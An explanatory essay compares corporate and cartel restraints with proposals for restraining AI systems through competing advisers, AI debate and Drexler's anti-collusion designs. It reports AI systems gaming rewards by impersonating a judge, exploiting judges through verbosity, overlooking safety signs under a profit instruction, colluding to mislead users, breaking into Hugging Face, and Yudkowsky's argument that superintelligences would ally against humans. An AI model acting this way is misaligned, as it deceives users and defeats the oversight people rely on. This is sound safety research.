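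Yudkowsky objects to Chiang's conclusion as well as Hanson's. He thinks that people who say superintelligence is no more dangerous than a corporation are treating a precedent as proof of safety, and that people who say corporations are the real danger are changing the subject, unless they have first shown that superintelligence would be harmless or is very unlikely. He also argues that corporations have different motives from a superintelligence because they consist entirely of people. Tobacco companies have acted like psychopaths towards the outside world, but their people might refuse to carry out a plan that turned them into paperclips, as a machine does to everything it can reach in a well-known thought experiment. A corporation seldom acts against the personal interests of all its directors, employees and shareholders at once.

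Corporate lawyers have long relied on the people inside companies to keep those companies in check. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita's remark that AI alignment "is quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance". Owners want managers to act for them, but managers have their own interests and know more about the business than the owners do. The usual remedies, such as bonuses, dismissal, lawsuits and prison, all work on human beings.

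### What restrains a company

Suppose a paint manufacturer switches to a cheaper solvent that makes some painters ill. Several things could happen:

- Painters buy another brand.
- A new company starts selling safer paint.
- Sales fall until the manufacturer cannot pay its debts and goes bankrupt.
- An investor sees that the managers have done badly, buys the company while its shares are cheap, and replaces them.
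- The government bans the solvent and fines the company.
- A prosecutor charges the director who hid the test results.
- A chemist at the company refuses to sign the safety report, or gives it to a journalist.

If a paint manufacturer uses a solvent that makes people ill, its customers, rivals, lenders and investors will punish it only if someone traces the illness to the paint, because they respond mainly to money. If the solvent harms people who live near the factory instead of painters, most customers have no reason to stop buying the paint.

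Bankruptcy is a weak restraint on a company that risks causing very large harm, because the company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a project would earn $2 million and has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so the project should not go ahead. But a company with $50 million in assets can lose at most that amount, so its expected loss is only $500,000 and the project looks profitable to its owners. Compulsory insurance could change this if insurers could estimate the risk.

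The law has more effect on corporations when it can punish individuals. Yudkowsky gives the example of a company whose staff assassinate a rival's chief executive. Even if the company profited, most of the gain would go to shareholders, while the people who organised the murder would risk prison. Any serious corporate crime has this problem, because particular people must agree to take the risk.

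Companies are mortal. In *The Mortality of Companies*, Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group had disappeared after roughly a decade, whatever their industry, and a company's chance of disappearing in a given year did not depend on its age. With a ten-year half-life, about 500 of 1,000 companies would remain after ten years, 250 after twenty, and one after a century.

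This is some of the best evidence that markets stop companies from entrenching themselves, since an old company is about as likely to disappear as a young one. But the study counts a merger as a disappearance, and a company that merges may continue the same business under another name. The study also doesn't show that badly behaved companies disappear sooner. A company can fail because it treated its workers well and a rival did not, and tobacco companies have been among the most durable businesses in America.

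### When companies stop competing

In a cartel, companies that should be competing agree to raise prices, limit output or divide up customers. Economists have studied hundreds of cartels, which are the closest historical parallel to AI systems that collude against the people their competition should protect.

Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed research on cartels in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). Cartels lasted about five years on average, but many collapsed within a year and others survived for a decade or more. Members sometimes cheated by secretly cutting their prices, as textbooks predict, but cartels had more trouble with new competitors and with market changes that forced members to renegotiate. The durable cartels tended to find ways to monitor their members. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, for example, a company that sold more than its agreed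 share in one year had to buy from members that had sold less.

John Connor (2014), in *Price-Fixing Overcharges*, collected 2,041 estimates of how much cartels raised prices. The median was 23% above what buyers would otherwise have paid. Marcel Boyer and Rachidi Kotchoni (2015) corrected for biases in the same estimates and got about 16%. Even the lower figure is well above the 10% average gain that US sentencing guidelines assume when courts set fines. These studies can include only discovered cartels, and the best-hidden ones may last longer or charge more.

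Governments have had most success against cartels by giving their members a reason to betray one another. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess escapes punishment, and the others pay fines. Suppose two companies each expect another $50 million of profit from their cartel, and the authorities have a 15% chance of discovering it without help. Discovery would cost each company $250 million, made up of a $200 million fine and the lost profit. The expected cost of staying silent is therefore 15% of $250 million, or $37.5 million. Confessing first costs more, because the company loses the $50 million of profit, so if each company trusts the other completely, both stay silent.

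If one company thinks there is a probability q that the other is about to confess, its expected cost of staying silent becomes 37.5 × (1 − q) + 250 × q, in millions of dollars. This exceeds the $50 million cost of confessing once q is greater than about 6%, so even a small suspicion makes confession the better choice. Each company knows that the other can do the same calculation, which gives it more reason to be suspicious. Without leniency, confessing would cost the full $250 million, and neither company would consider it.

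The US Department of Justice introduced a leniency policy for cartel members in 1978, but few companies used it while prosecutors could decide case by case who deserved it. In 1993 the department made leniency automatic for the first company to report a cartel that was not yet under investigation, and extended the protection to employees who cooperated. Applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. The best-known case was a worldwide vitamin cartel that broke up in 1999. The French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed and paid no criminal fine in the United States, while Roche paid $500 million and BASF $225 million.

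Nathan Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, estimated that the 1993 reform raised the rate at which the authorities detected cartels by about 62% and cut the rate at which new ones formed by about 59%. Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so he inferred these changes from the number of discoveries, which rose just after the reform and then fell below its earlier level. That would be expected if the authorities first caught existing cartels and then had fewer new ones to catch.

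Leniency programmes work because the members of a cartel do not fully trust one another, and because a government outside the cartel can punish it. They also need an agreement that members can confess to, which may not exist if sellers let software set their prices. Rival AI systems might distrust one another as companies do, but copies of the same system might not.

### How tobacco companies escaped

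In December 1953, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the main American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. In a statement published in more than 400 newspapers the following month, they said they believed their products were not injurious to health and promised to pay for research. For decades after, they paid for research and publicity that made the link look uncertain. A 1969 memo from one company, Brown & Williamson, contains the line "Doubt is our product". In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the industry had conspired for decades to deceive the public. The US Surgeon General estimated in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans since 1964.

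The companies competed fiercely throughout this time over flavour, image and filters. No company could tell smokers that its rivals' cigarettes caused cancer without raising questions about its own. Customers stayed because nicotine is addictive and because lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts to smoke. Bankruptcy and takeover did not threaten such profitable businesses either. Philip Morris was rich enough to buy the food companies General Foods and Kraft in the 1980s.

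A mixture of law and conscience eventually worked. A paralegal, Merrell Williams, secretly copied thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's internal documents. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, told the public in 1996 what its executives knew about nicotine. Such evidence helped the states win their settlement, 44 years after the newspaper statement. Competition between the companies did almost nothing because every rival's product had the same flaw, and the law was slow because the companies hid what they knew. A slow remedy could still work because cigarettes do not get better at evading regulators.

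### If AI systems did the work

Hanson expects the same restraints to keep working on AI. *Can't we limit damage from AI systems*, another answer from AISafety.info, illustrates his view with a household robot that is told to put a knife in the dishwasher and stabs its owner instead. The owner or the surviving family can sue the manufacturer and buy a different brand next time, so manufacturers gradually learn to make safer robots. But this works only if AI systems do not bypass or destroy the legal system. In the comments on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a defender of Hanson's view pointed out that companies track revenue closely, so they would soon notice if unhappy customers were leaving. Another commenter replied that a misaligned superintelligence would not upset customers while it still needed them.

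*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes bringing AI agents within reach of the law through "A-corps", legal entities that would be run by AI systems and hold their own assets. If an A-corp broke the law, a court could confiscate its assets or dissolve it. One objection is that this would give resources to a system that was only pretending to behave. The paper replies that such a system would want resources anyway, and without an A-corp would acquire them less visibly. It also predicts that the AI systems running A-corps would develop their own rules to guard against misaligned agents working under them. The proposal would probably work best on AI systems that want to stay in business. It would be much weaker against a system that could hide its assets from the courts, or that needed them only until it was ready to act.

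Replacing employees would also remove people like Wigand and Williams. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested how language models working for a company judge borderline signs of a safety problem. The models were more likely to let such signs pass when one sentence in their instructions named profitability as the main objective, even though nothing told them to play down risk. Milder phrases such as "sound business judgment" had the same effect. The experiment used a simplified scenario with a single document per trial, and the effect appeared only in borderline cases. It shows that a company can make AI employees less cautious without intending to, and that a company using the same model in a thousand jobs would do so in all of them. It does not show that AI employees would be worse than people, since human managers under pressure to make money also overlook warnings. But if a developer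 managed to train a model to report serious wrongdoing, every office that used it would have a potential whistleblower.

The table below assumes a company that people still own, but whose managers and staff are AI systems.

| Restraint | What it relies on | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leaving | Buyers who notice the harm and can go elsewhere | Yes, as long as the company needs their money. It fails if the AI systems hide the harm until customers depend on them. |
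| New rivals | Newcomers who can get staff and money | Partly. AI workers may make it cheaper to start a company, but the owners of the best models can refuse to supply a competitor. |
| Bankruptcy | Managers and owners who lose out when the company fails | Partly. The company can still fail, but the same AI model can carry on working elsewhere. |
| Takeover | New owners who can replace bad managers | Partly. Switching to another model may be easier than dismissing a board, but only if the system in charge allows it and the new model is different. |
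| Law and fines | Courts that can discover the offence and seize assets | Only while the AI systems stay within reach of the courts, as *How to Count AIs* hopes A-corps would. |
| Personal liability | Individuals who fear prison | Not for the AI systems. Lawmakers could punish owners or developers instead, but these people may not know what the systems are doing. |
| Leniency for cartel members who confess | Members who distrust one another and fear punishment | Uncertain. Developers might train AI systems to report collusion, but copies of one model may have no reason to betray each other. |
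| Conscience of employees | Staff who refuse orders or talk to outsiders | Only if developers build it in and owners do not weaken it, as the profit instruction did in *The Profit Alignment Problem*. |

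## How rival AI advisers can serve a user better than any one of them

If AI systems ran companies, customers could still leave a company that served them badly. Similar competition could help people who use AI for advice. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove that a user who consults several AI advisers can sometimes do almost as well as with one perfectly aligned adviser, even if every adviser's goals differ from the user's. This supports the claim that competition benefits users, without assuming that anyone knows how to align a single system.

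### The players and the order of moves

In the model, a user with several advisers must choose an action, such as which drug to prescribe. The best choice depends on facts the advisers know more about. The advisers also have their own preferences about the choice, perhaps because a drug company paid for their development. A utility, which is a number from 0 to 1, measures how much the user or an adviser likes each outcome.

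The game goes as follows:

1. Each developer fixes a rule for how its adviser will reply at every point in any conversation. This corresponds to training a model and releasing it.
2. The user learns how each adviser behaves and decides how to question them.
3. Chance settles the facts of the case, and the user and the advisers each see some of them.
4. The user talks to every adviser separately.
5. The user acts, and everyone receives the utility that follows from that action.

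Collina and colleagues study the game's Nash equilibria, in which no adviser could do better by changing its rule while the others keep theirs.

Their main assumption is that the user's utility is close to some weighted average of the advisers' utilities. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a when the facts are y, and let U₁(a, y) to U_k(a, y) be the utilities of k advisers. The condition holds with error ε if there are weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

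|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts. The constant is harmless, because adding the same amount to every option does not change which one is best. Mathematicians call the set of all weighted averages a convex hull. If the advisers were three points on a map, the hull would be the triangle between them, and the user would have to be inside it or close by. Another adviser can only make the hull larger, so the condition becomes easier to meet as more advisers enter the market. Nobody in the game needs to know the weights.

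### A choice between two drugs

Suppose drug X would give a patient a benefit of 0.6 and drug Y a benefit of 0.5. The doctor cares only about the patient. Her two advisers care about the patient too, but one gets a bonus of 0.3 if she prescribes Y, and the other gets 0.3 if she prescribes X.

| | Drug X | Drug Y |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the patient | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Adviser with the bonus for Y | 0.60 | 0.80 |
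| Adviser with the bonus for X | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two advisers | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The average ranks the drugs as the patient would. It is 0.15 too high for both drugs, so the condition holds exactly, with c = −0.15 and ε = 0. Collina and colleagues give a similar example, in which each drug has one manufacturer and every manufacturer sponsors an adviser, so the biases cancel out.

Suppose that half of all patients respond the other way round, getting 0.5 from X and 0.6 from Y, and that only the advisers can tell the two groups apart. Without their information, a doctor who prescribes Y to everyone gets 0.55 on average. The adviser with the bonus for X also gets 0.55, because it never earns its bonus. If it told the doctor the truth about every patient, half of them would get X, and its average would rise to 0.75, with 0.6 from patient outcomes and 0.15 from the bonus. It therefore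 has a reason to be honest, and the doctor ends up with 0.6. If the doctor started by prescribing X to everyone, the other adviser would have the same reason to be honest.

Now suppose both advisers get the bonus for Y. Each averages 0.85 if the doctor prescribes Y to everyone and only 0.75 if the doctor learns the truth, so both keep quiet. For the first patient, both advisers value X at 0.6 and Y at 0.8, so no weighting of their values ranks X first. The smallest possible ε is now 0.15. The theorems allow the user to lose up to 2ε, so they guarantee the doctor only 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which is less than the 0.55 the doctor can get without any advice. The tobacco companies were in much the same position, since none of them could gain by telling smokers the truth.

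The protection also fails if nobody profits from the best option. Suppose a change of diet would give the first patient a benefit of 0.65 but earn no adviser a bonus. When the advisers disagree about the drugs, their estimates average 0.65 for the diet and 0.75 for X, so X looks better than the diet. Weighting the advisers differently does not help, because any weighting that brings X below 0.65 raises Y above 0.75. Competition between drug companies can correct a bias towards one drug, but not a shared bias towards selling drugs.

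### What the theorems guarantee

Collina and colleagues prove three main theorems, which differ in how the user behaves.

Suppose the user consults all the advisers and uses their answers perfectly. If a perfectly aligned adviser could lead this user to the best action, then in every equilibrium the user gets at least what that adviser would have provided, minus 2ε. The proof generalises the drug example. In equilibrium, no adviser would gain by switching to the rule that a perfectly aligned adviser would use, so the weighted average of the advisers' utilities would not rise. That average matches the user's utility to within ε before and after the switch, so the switch could raise the user's utility by at most 2ε.

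The next theorem allows for an imperfect user, who honestly reports at each point how good each option seems and then usually picks the one that seems best. It also assumes that the user's knowledge and the advisers' knowledge overlap, so that having one makes the other less valuable. Such a user still gets close to the best possible result if the conversation is long enough, but the formula requires impractically long conversations. For a choice between two drugs, with a 1% chance of failure, it takes about 38 billion rounds just to bring one of the error terms down to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem gives no practical reason to expect it.

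The remaining theorem is closer to how people buy software. The user tries out the advisers, works out which one would be most useful on average, and then consults only that one. The user again loses at most 2ε, but this theorem does not assume that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead the user to the best action. If the user were losing more than 2ε, at least one adviser would prefer the outcome of perfect advice and could get chosen by offering it.

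The advisers must also take their rivals into account, as Collina and colleagues show with an example of a judge and two lawyers. Two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a utility of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 2 if a guilty defendant is convicted, 1 if an innocent one is convicted, and 0 for any acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 if an innocent defendant is acquitted, 1 if a guilty one is acquitted, and 0 for any conviction. The lawyers' utilities therefore add up to the judge's.

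Suppose each lawyer plans as if the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because a judge without information convicts everyone. The defence lawyer describes all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones as innocent, which is just enough truth to make the judge acquit everyone described that way. The judge's average payoff is then 5/3, the same as from convicting everyone without listening. But the prosecutor averages 2/3 and could get 4/3 by revealing who is guilty. A prosecutor who knew what the defence was doing would therefore tell the truth, and the judge would get the full 2. Asking several chatbots the same question offers this protection only if their developers design them to take the competition into account.

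### Whether real advisers would meet the condition

The condition could hold because of opposed commercial interests, as with the drugs, or because developers try to match the user's preferences and miss in different directions. In the second case, their errors tend to cancel out. Collina and colleagues prove that a simple average of k independent advisers is within ε of the user's utility, with probability at least 1 − δ, if k is greater than

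(ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ) / (2ε²)

With 10 possible actions, 100 possible states of the facts, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 530 advisers, but only a handful of companies make leading AI models. Fewer advisers might be enough if the weights fit the user well, a possibility the researchers tested with language models.

In one test, GPT-4.1 mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS collection when instructed to answer as an everyday person with common sense. These scores stood in for the user's preferences. The researchers then had another model reword the instruction 100 times, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the scenarios again under each version, producing 100 "advisers". They chose weights for averaging the advisers' scores using four fifths of the scenarios and measured the error on the rest. With all 100 advisers, the best weighted average had about 52% less squared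 error than the best single adviser.

In another test, the user's preferences were people's average film ratings in the MovieLens database, and the advisers were again 100 rewordings of one instruction. The error fell by 71% when the weights had to add up to 1, and by 75% when they only had to be non-negative. A simple average of all the advisers did worse than the best single one. When the weights did not have to add up to 1, only about 18 of the 100 advisers had any weight in the ETHICS test, and about 26 in the MovieLens test.

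These advisers were all the same model, unlike competing products. The rewordings gave it 100 small and fairly random errors, which are ideal for cancelling out. Separate companies would supply far fewer advisers, and their models might all be wrong in the same direction. The researchers also tried instructions that differed more, such as "utilitarian philosopher", "legal analyst" or "action movie fan", and got similar results, but still with the same model.

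A test with opinion polls came closer to a real market. It compared the answers of nine language models with those of people in American surveys. Across a wide range of questions, a weighted average of the models matched people's opinions better than any single model did. This shows only that suitable weights exist, and the models were not competing for users.

The researchers also simulated the game in which the user picks one adviser, using three small tables of utilities. The advisers took turns changing their behaviour until none could gain by changing again. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts and sometimes much better, and in most cases adding a second adviser brought a significant gain.

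Two of the tables are weak tests of the theory, though. In one of the invented tables, the best option is worth 0.92 to the user in each of three situations, but a safe option is worth 0.78 in all of them, so the user could get 0.78 without any advice. The closest weighted average of the five advisers' utilities misses the user's by about 0.42, so the theorem guarantees the user only about 0.08. In the table based on film ratings, drama fans' ratings come within 0.025 of the average viewer's after a constant shift, so a single adviser would already be nearly aligned.

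### Users who want different things

The best adviser for one user may be the worst for another. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extended the model to many users. They found that if developers can treat each user differently, a version of the convex hull condition protects every user separately. But if everyone gets the same AI model, an equilibrium can exist in which the advisers tell nobody anything useful.

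Suppose an investor can buy one of two shares, only one of which will rise, or leave the money in the bank. Picking the right share is worth 1 and leaving the money in the bank is worth 2/3. The only adviser benefits when the investor does well, so it reveals the right share. Then a second investor arrives, and the adviser's owner would much prefer this one to leave the money in the bank. If the adviser must behave the same way with both investors, the owner does best when it reveals nothing, and the first investor's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3. A personalised adviser could withhold the answer from the second investor and still help the first.

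This complicates the hope that open models will make competition safer, because the paper treats a model that anyone can download as behaving the same way with everybody. The paper proves a guarantee for such models, but under the stricter condition that each adviser's utility is close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities. In a test with polling data and only one model, the guarantee allowed the worst-served group a loss between 14 and more than 20,000 times the error in the fit. Adding one or two more models greatly reduced this multiple.

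### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a simpler contest, called AI safety via debate. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. One system's gain is the other's loss. Collina and colleagues describe their model as extending this idea to more than two systems, whose goals may partly overlap and concern what the user does rather than who wins.

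The proposal relies on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Suppose one system claims that 1,024 invoices add up to $900,000, when the true total is $1 million. Its opponent asks for the totals of the first 512 and the last 512. If these add up to $900,000, at least one must be false, and the opponent challenges that one. After ten rounds of halving, the dispute is about a single invoice, which the judge can read. A system that gave the true total could survive every challenge, so a judge who can check only one invoice can still settle a dispute about all of them.

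Irving and his co-authors made this precise using the theory of computation. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they showed that if both systems play optimally, a judge with limited time can reach correct answers to any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. A single adviser can convince the same judge only when there is a short proof to check, such as a completed sudoku. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) adds that PSPACE is exactly what debate can cover when the number of rounds grows polynomially with the length of the question.

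The theorem assumes optimal play, which real systems may not manage. A dishonest system might construct an argument so long and tangled that its honest opponent cannot find the mistake in it. Researchers call this the obfuscated argument problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents rules under which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. This holds only for "sufficiently stable" problems, roughly those where small errors in judging the parts of an argument do not change the conclusion.

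A debate can mislead a judge even when it reaches the truth. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the way true evidence is framed can affect how a judge interprets it. For example, two debaters might agree on an operation's risks, but a patient may react differently to "90% survive" than to "10% die".

### How well debate works in practice

The results for human judges are encouraging but modest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people. Non-experts chose between two opposite statements about little-known developments in science and technology, before and after reading a debate in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of them. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single system argued for one of the statements, accuracy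 did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Groups that combined their judgments by weighted voting did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

After a debate between highly capable systems, individual judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, possibly by chance. When several copies of one AI model deliberated together, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one.

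Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One AI model solved programming or logic problems, a copy of it criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Compared with hearing only the solver's defence, debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, and further rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement.

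The experiment most relevant to competition as a safety mechanism used debate to train a model. Developers often train models by having another AI system score their answers, but a model can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one of Google's Gemini models on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and its scores rose even though its answers got worse.

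The researchers then trained the same model to play both solver and critic, and whatever the judge awarded to one, the other lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when a program that knew the right answers gave the scores. With the critic, accuracy also stayed close to its peak, whereas without the critic it fell as training continued. This stability matters because developers without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training. Debate helped even when the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, because training taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

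However, the critic did not become honest. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions, but it earned points only when the solver lost them, so it learned to find fault with everything. Without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at great length, which impressed the judge. The researchers think players will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. They limited the critic to 150 words, although this could also stop it from explaining a subtle error.

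In this experiment, opposed rewards were enough to make two copies of one model oppose each other. This is some evidence against the worry that copies will always side with one another. But neither copy had anything to gain except its score, and a system with goals of its own might cooperate with its copy to pursue them.

### What users, advisers and developers must do

The theorems depend on users being able to compare advisers, because advisers gain nothing by offering better advice if users cannot recognise it. Collina and colleagues assume that the user knows how each adviser behaves and draws the correct conclusions from what it says. People can quickly find out whether they like the films an adviser recommends, but a doctor may wait years to learn that another drug would have been better. In the debate experiments, judges often chose wrongly even after seeing two opposing arguments.

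Collina and colleagues also assume that developers cannot change an adviser after releasing it. This is reasonable for an AI model with fixed weights and no memory. But an AI agent that remembers its users could give excellent advice while a hospital was deciding which system to buy, then gradually come to favour its sponsor's drugs. They acknowledge that such agents would need a different model, and that finding an equilibrium is computationally hard even in simpler games. Real advisers may therefore never reach one.

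Collusion can defeat the protection even when the convex hull condition holds exactly. Suppose one adviser gets a bonus of 0.4 for Y and the other a bonus of 0.1 for X, with the same two kinds of patient as before. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 still recover the patients' ranking. If both advisers are honest, the one with the bonus for Y averages 0.8 and the other 0.65. If both keep quiet and the doctor prescribes Y to everyone, they average 0.95 and 0.55. The adviser with the bonus for X would lose 0.10 from this silence, while its rival would gain 0.15. If utilities are in money, the rival can pay 0.12 for silence and both come out ahead, while the doctor's patients get 0.55 instead of 0.6. A Nash equilibrium doesn't prevent this because it rules out only gains that one adviser can make by changing its own strategy. Eric Drexler's proposals for AI systems that compete to propose and criticise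 plans are meant to make such deals harder.

Finally, the advisers in the model can only advise. Each adviser's utility depends on what the user does, so the worst an adviser can do is mislead the user, and one honest rival can correct this. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did not need to persuade anyone there to let them in. The theorems don't cover whether a rival could have stopped those models, so they are not evidence that competing AI systems could restrain one that acts on its own.

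## When rivals have reason to collude

In the drug example, one adviser could pay the other to keep quiet. But the other could take the money, tell the doctor the truth anyway, and earn its bonus as well. Members of a cartel face the same problem, because no court will enforce their agreement. Economists have worked out when such an agreement can hold without a court.

### When a cartel can last

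Suppose two companies sell the same product every month. While both keep the price high, each earns 10 a month. If one secretly undercuts the other, it earns 18 for one month. After that neither trusts the other, so both charge the competitive price and earn 4 a month. At that price, each company earns as much as it can in a single month, given what the other charges.

Whether cheating pays depends on how much the companies care about later months. Let δ be the weight a company puts on next month's profit compared with this month's. It is below 1 because money now can earn interest, and because the company might not be in business next month. A loyal company's profits are worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). A cheat's profits are worth 18 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Loyalty pays at least as well if

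δ ≥ (18 − 10)/(18 − 4) = 0.57

In general, rivals can sustain collusion only if δ, the weight they put on next period's profit relative to this period's, reaches a threshold. That threshold is the profit from cheating minus the cartel profit, divided by the profit from cheating minus the competitive profit. In a market that opens only once, δ is zero, so cheating is always more profitable.

With n identical sellers, each earns 1/n of the cartel's profit. A seller that cuts its price slightly takes every customer for one round, and then the price falls to cost. The threshold discount factor for collusion is therefore 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.

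Even 0.9 is easy to reach if sellers react quickly. A company that discounts the future by 10% a year puts a weight of about 0.9997 on profits one day later. If its rivals could see and answer a price cut within a day, the formula would allow a cartel of more than 3,000 sellers. A real cartel of that size would fail because its members would struggle to agree on a price and find out who was breaking the agreement, difficulties the formula leaves out. In the example with two companies, if cheating went unnoticed for two months instead of one, the threshold would rise from 0.57 to 0.76. If instead a regulator paid 12 to a member that betrayed the cartel, cheating would bring in 30 in the first month, and the threshold would rise from 0.57 to 0.77.

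### Drexler's case that designers can prevent collusion

A common objection to using AI systems to check one another is that sufficiently intelligent systems would inevitably collude. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) answered this objection by considering systems that only answer questions, and assumed that any of them might lie in pursuit of its own goals. It listed five conditions that help such systems collude, each paired with an opposite condition that disrupts collusion. Drexler added a sixth pair, about communication, when he revised the argument in 2022, and his 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, includes all six.

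| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion |
|---|---|
| There are few systems | There are many systems |
| A plot can succeed without all of them | One defector can ruin the plot |
| They have similar histories and goals | They have different histories and opposed goals |
| Any system can talk to any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
| They make repeated decisions that the others can observe | They make one-off decisions that the others mostly cannot observe |
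| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Several of these conditions correspond to terms in the cartel formula. A one-off decision makes δ zero, hidden actions delay the detection of cheating, and opposed goals increase the gain from it.

Having many systems helps much less if a plot can succeed without all of them. Suppose each of twenty systems independently has a 50% chance of joining a plot. If the plot needs all twenty, the chance of getting them is about one in a million. If it needs only seven, the chance is 94%. One of Drexler's readers argued similarly that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup.

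Drexler's design for using AI on large tasks tries to create the disruptive conditions. Suppose a city wants protection from floods:

1. Several AI models compete to write plans and to criticise one another's plans.
2. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems and explain the options.
3. Specialised AI agents each carry out a small part of the plan, and compete to do it reliably, on time and within budget.
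4. Other AI systems monitor the work and report to people, who can change the plan.

To hide a weakness in the flood barrier, a model would need every critic to miss it or stay silent. It would not know which critics would read the plan, and could not ask them for help. Each critic would have a reason to report the weakness, since its job is to find faults.

Drexler argues that good engineering would produce most of these features anyway. Developers want several proposals because some will be bad, and they want critics for the same reason. A fixed model without memory of earlier questions gives more consistent answers and cannot build up a relationship with a critic. Drexler also suggested that engineers could deny the systems a shared clock, to keep them from timing a joint move, or rerun a system from a saved state with different questions to see whether its account stayed consistent.

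He rejects the usual picture in which people face a group of artificial minds. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his 2026 summary of his work, begins from the idea that "intelligence is a resource, not an entity". On this view, a company could buy superhuman planning the way it buys electricity, without creating anything with plans of its own. As of 2026, this is the most doubtful part of his case, because developers already sell agents that pursue a task for long periods and find their own ways around obstacles. But his argument about collusion does not depend on it, because there he supposes that the systems may have dangerous goals.

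Drexler claims only that some arrangements of untrustworthy AI systems would resist collusion. He points out that one arrangement that fails does not refute this, and that his opponents would need to show that nearly all arrangements fail. People who hope a competitive AI market will keep everyone safe need a much stronger claim, because nobody designs a market to meet his conditions for resisting collusion.

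### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky has long opposed schemes of this kind. In *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015), Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, quotes his maxim that anyone who does not know how to reach a goal safely with one AI should not imagine doing it safely with two or more. Christiano thought the maxim was an important mistake. Drexler cites Christiano's remark that the case for robust collusion rests on "a lot of implicit assumptions".

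In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky considers a world with twenty superintelligences that have different goals. He expects them to cooperate with one another and not with humanity, even if they don't like each other or want the same things. If they all obeyed people, people would keep control of most resources, but by acting together they could take those resources and divide them, so that each got more of what it wanted.

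Yudkowsky made the same argument in reply to Drexler's 2022 post. He wrote that if twenty entities much smarter than us could all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think we could arrange matters so that they don't. Each could simulate a range of possible minds to estimate how the others were likely to think, and cooperate if enough of them seemed likely to do the same. People could not join in, because they cannot simulate a superintelligence well enough to know whether it will keep a promise. If they could, he added, they would not need a complicated arrangement of rivals, since they could make a deal with one AI system they understood.

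*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* gives an example of cooperation without communication. Police question three suspects separately before they can agree on a story. Two of them know each other well, and each guesses that the other will claim they were at a certain café. The third doesn't know them and invents something else, so his story stands out as a lie. The other two exposed him unintentionally, because they couldn't predict what he would say.

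The post also argues that expecting AI systems to ally against people doesn't require an unusual theory of decision-making. It imagines two colonial powers that hate each other and arrive in the same tribe's territory. A clever member of the tribe tries to play them off against each other, but meets each side only occasionally and misses most of what they mean. The colonisers' envoys meet constantly. One of them soon uses the tribe's offer as a bargaining chip, the other makes a better offer, and the two settle their differences at the tribe's expense. They can do this despite their hatred because they have far more chances to bargain with each other than the tribe has with either of them.

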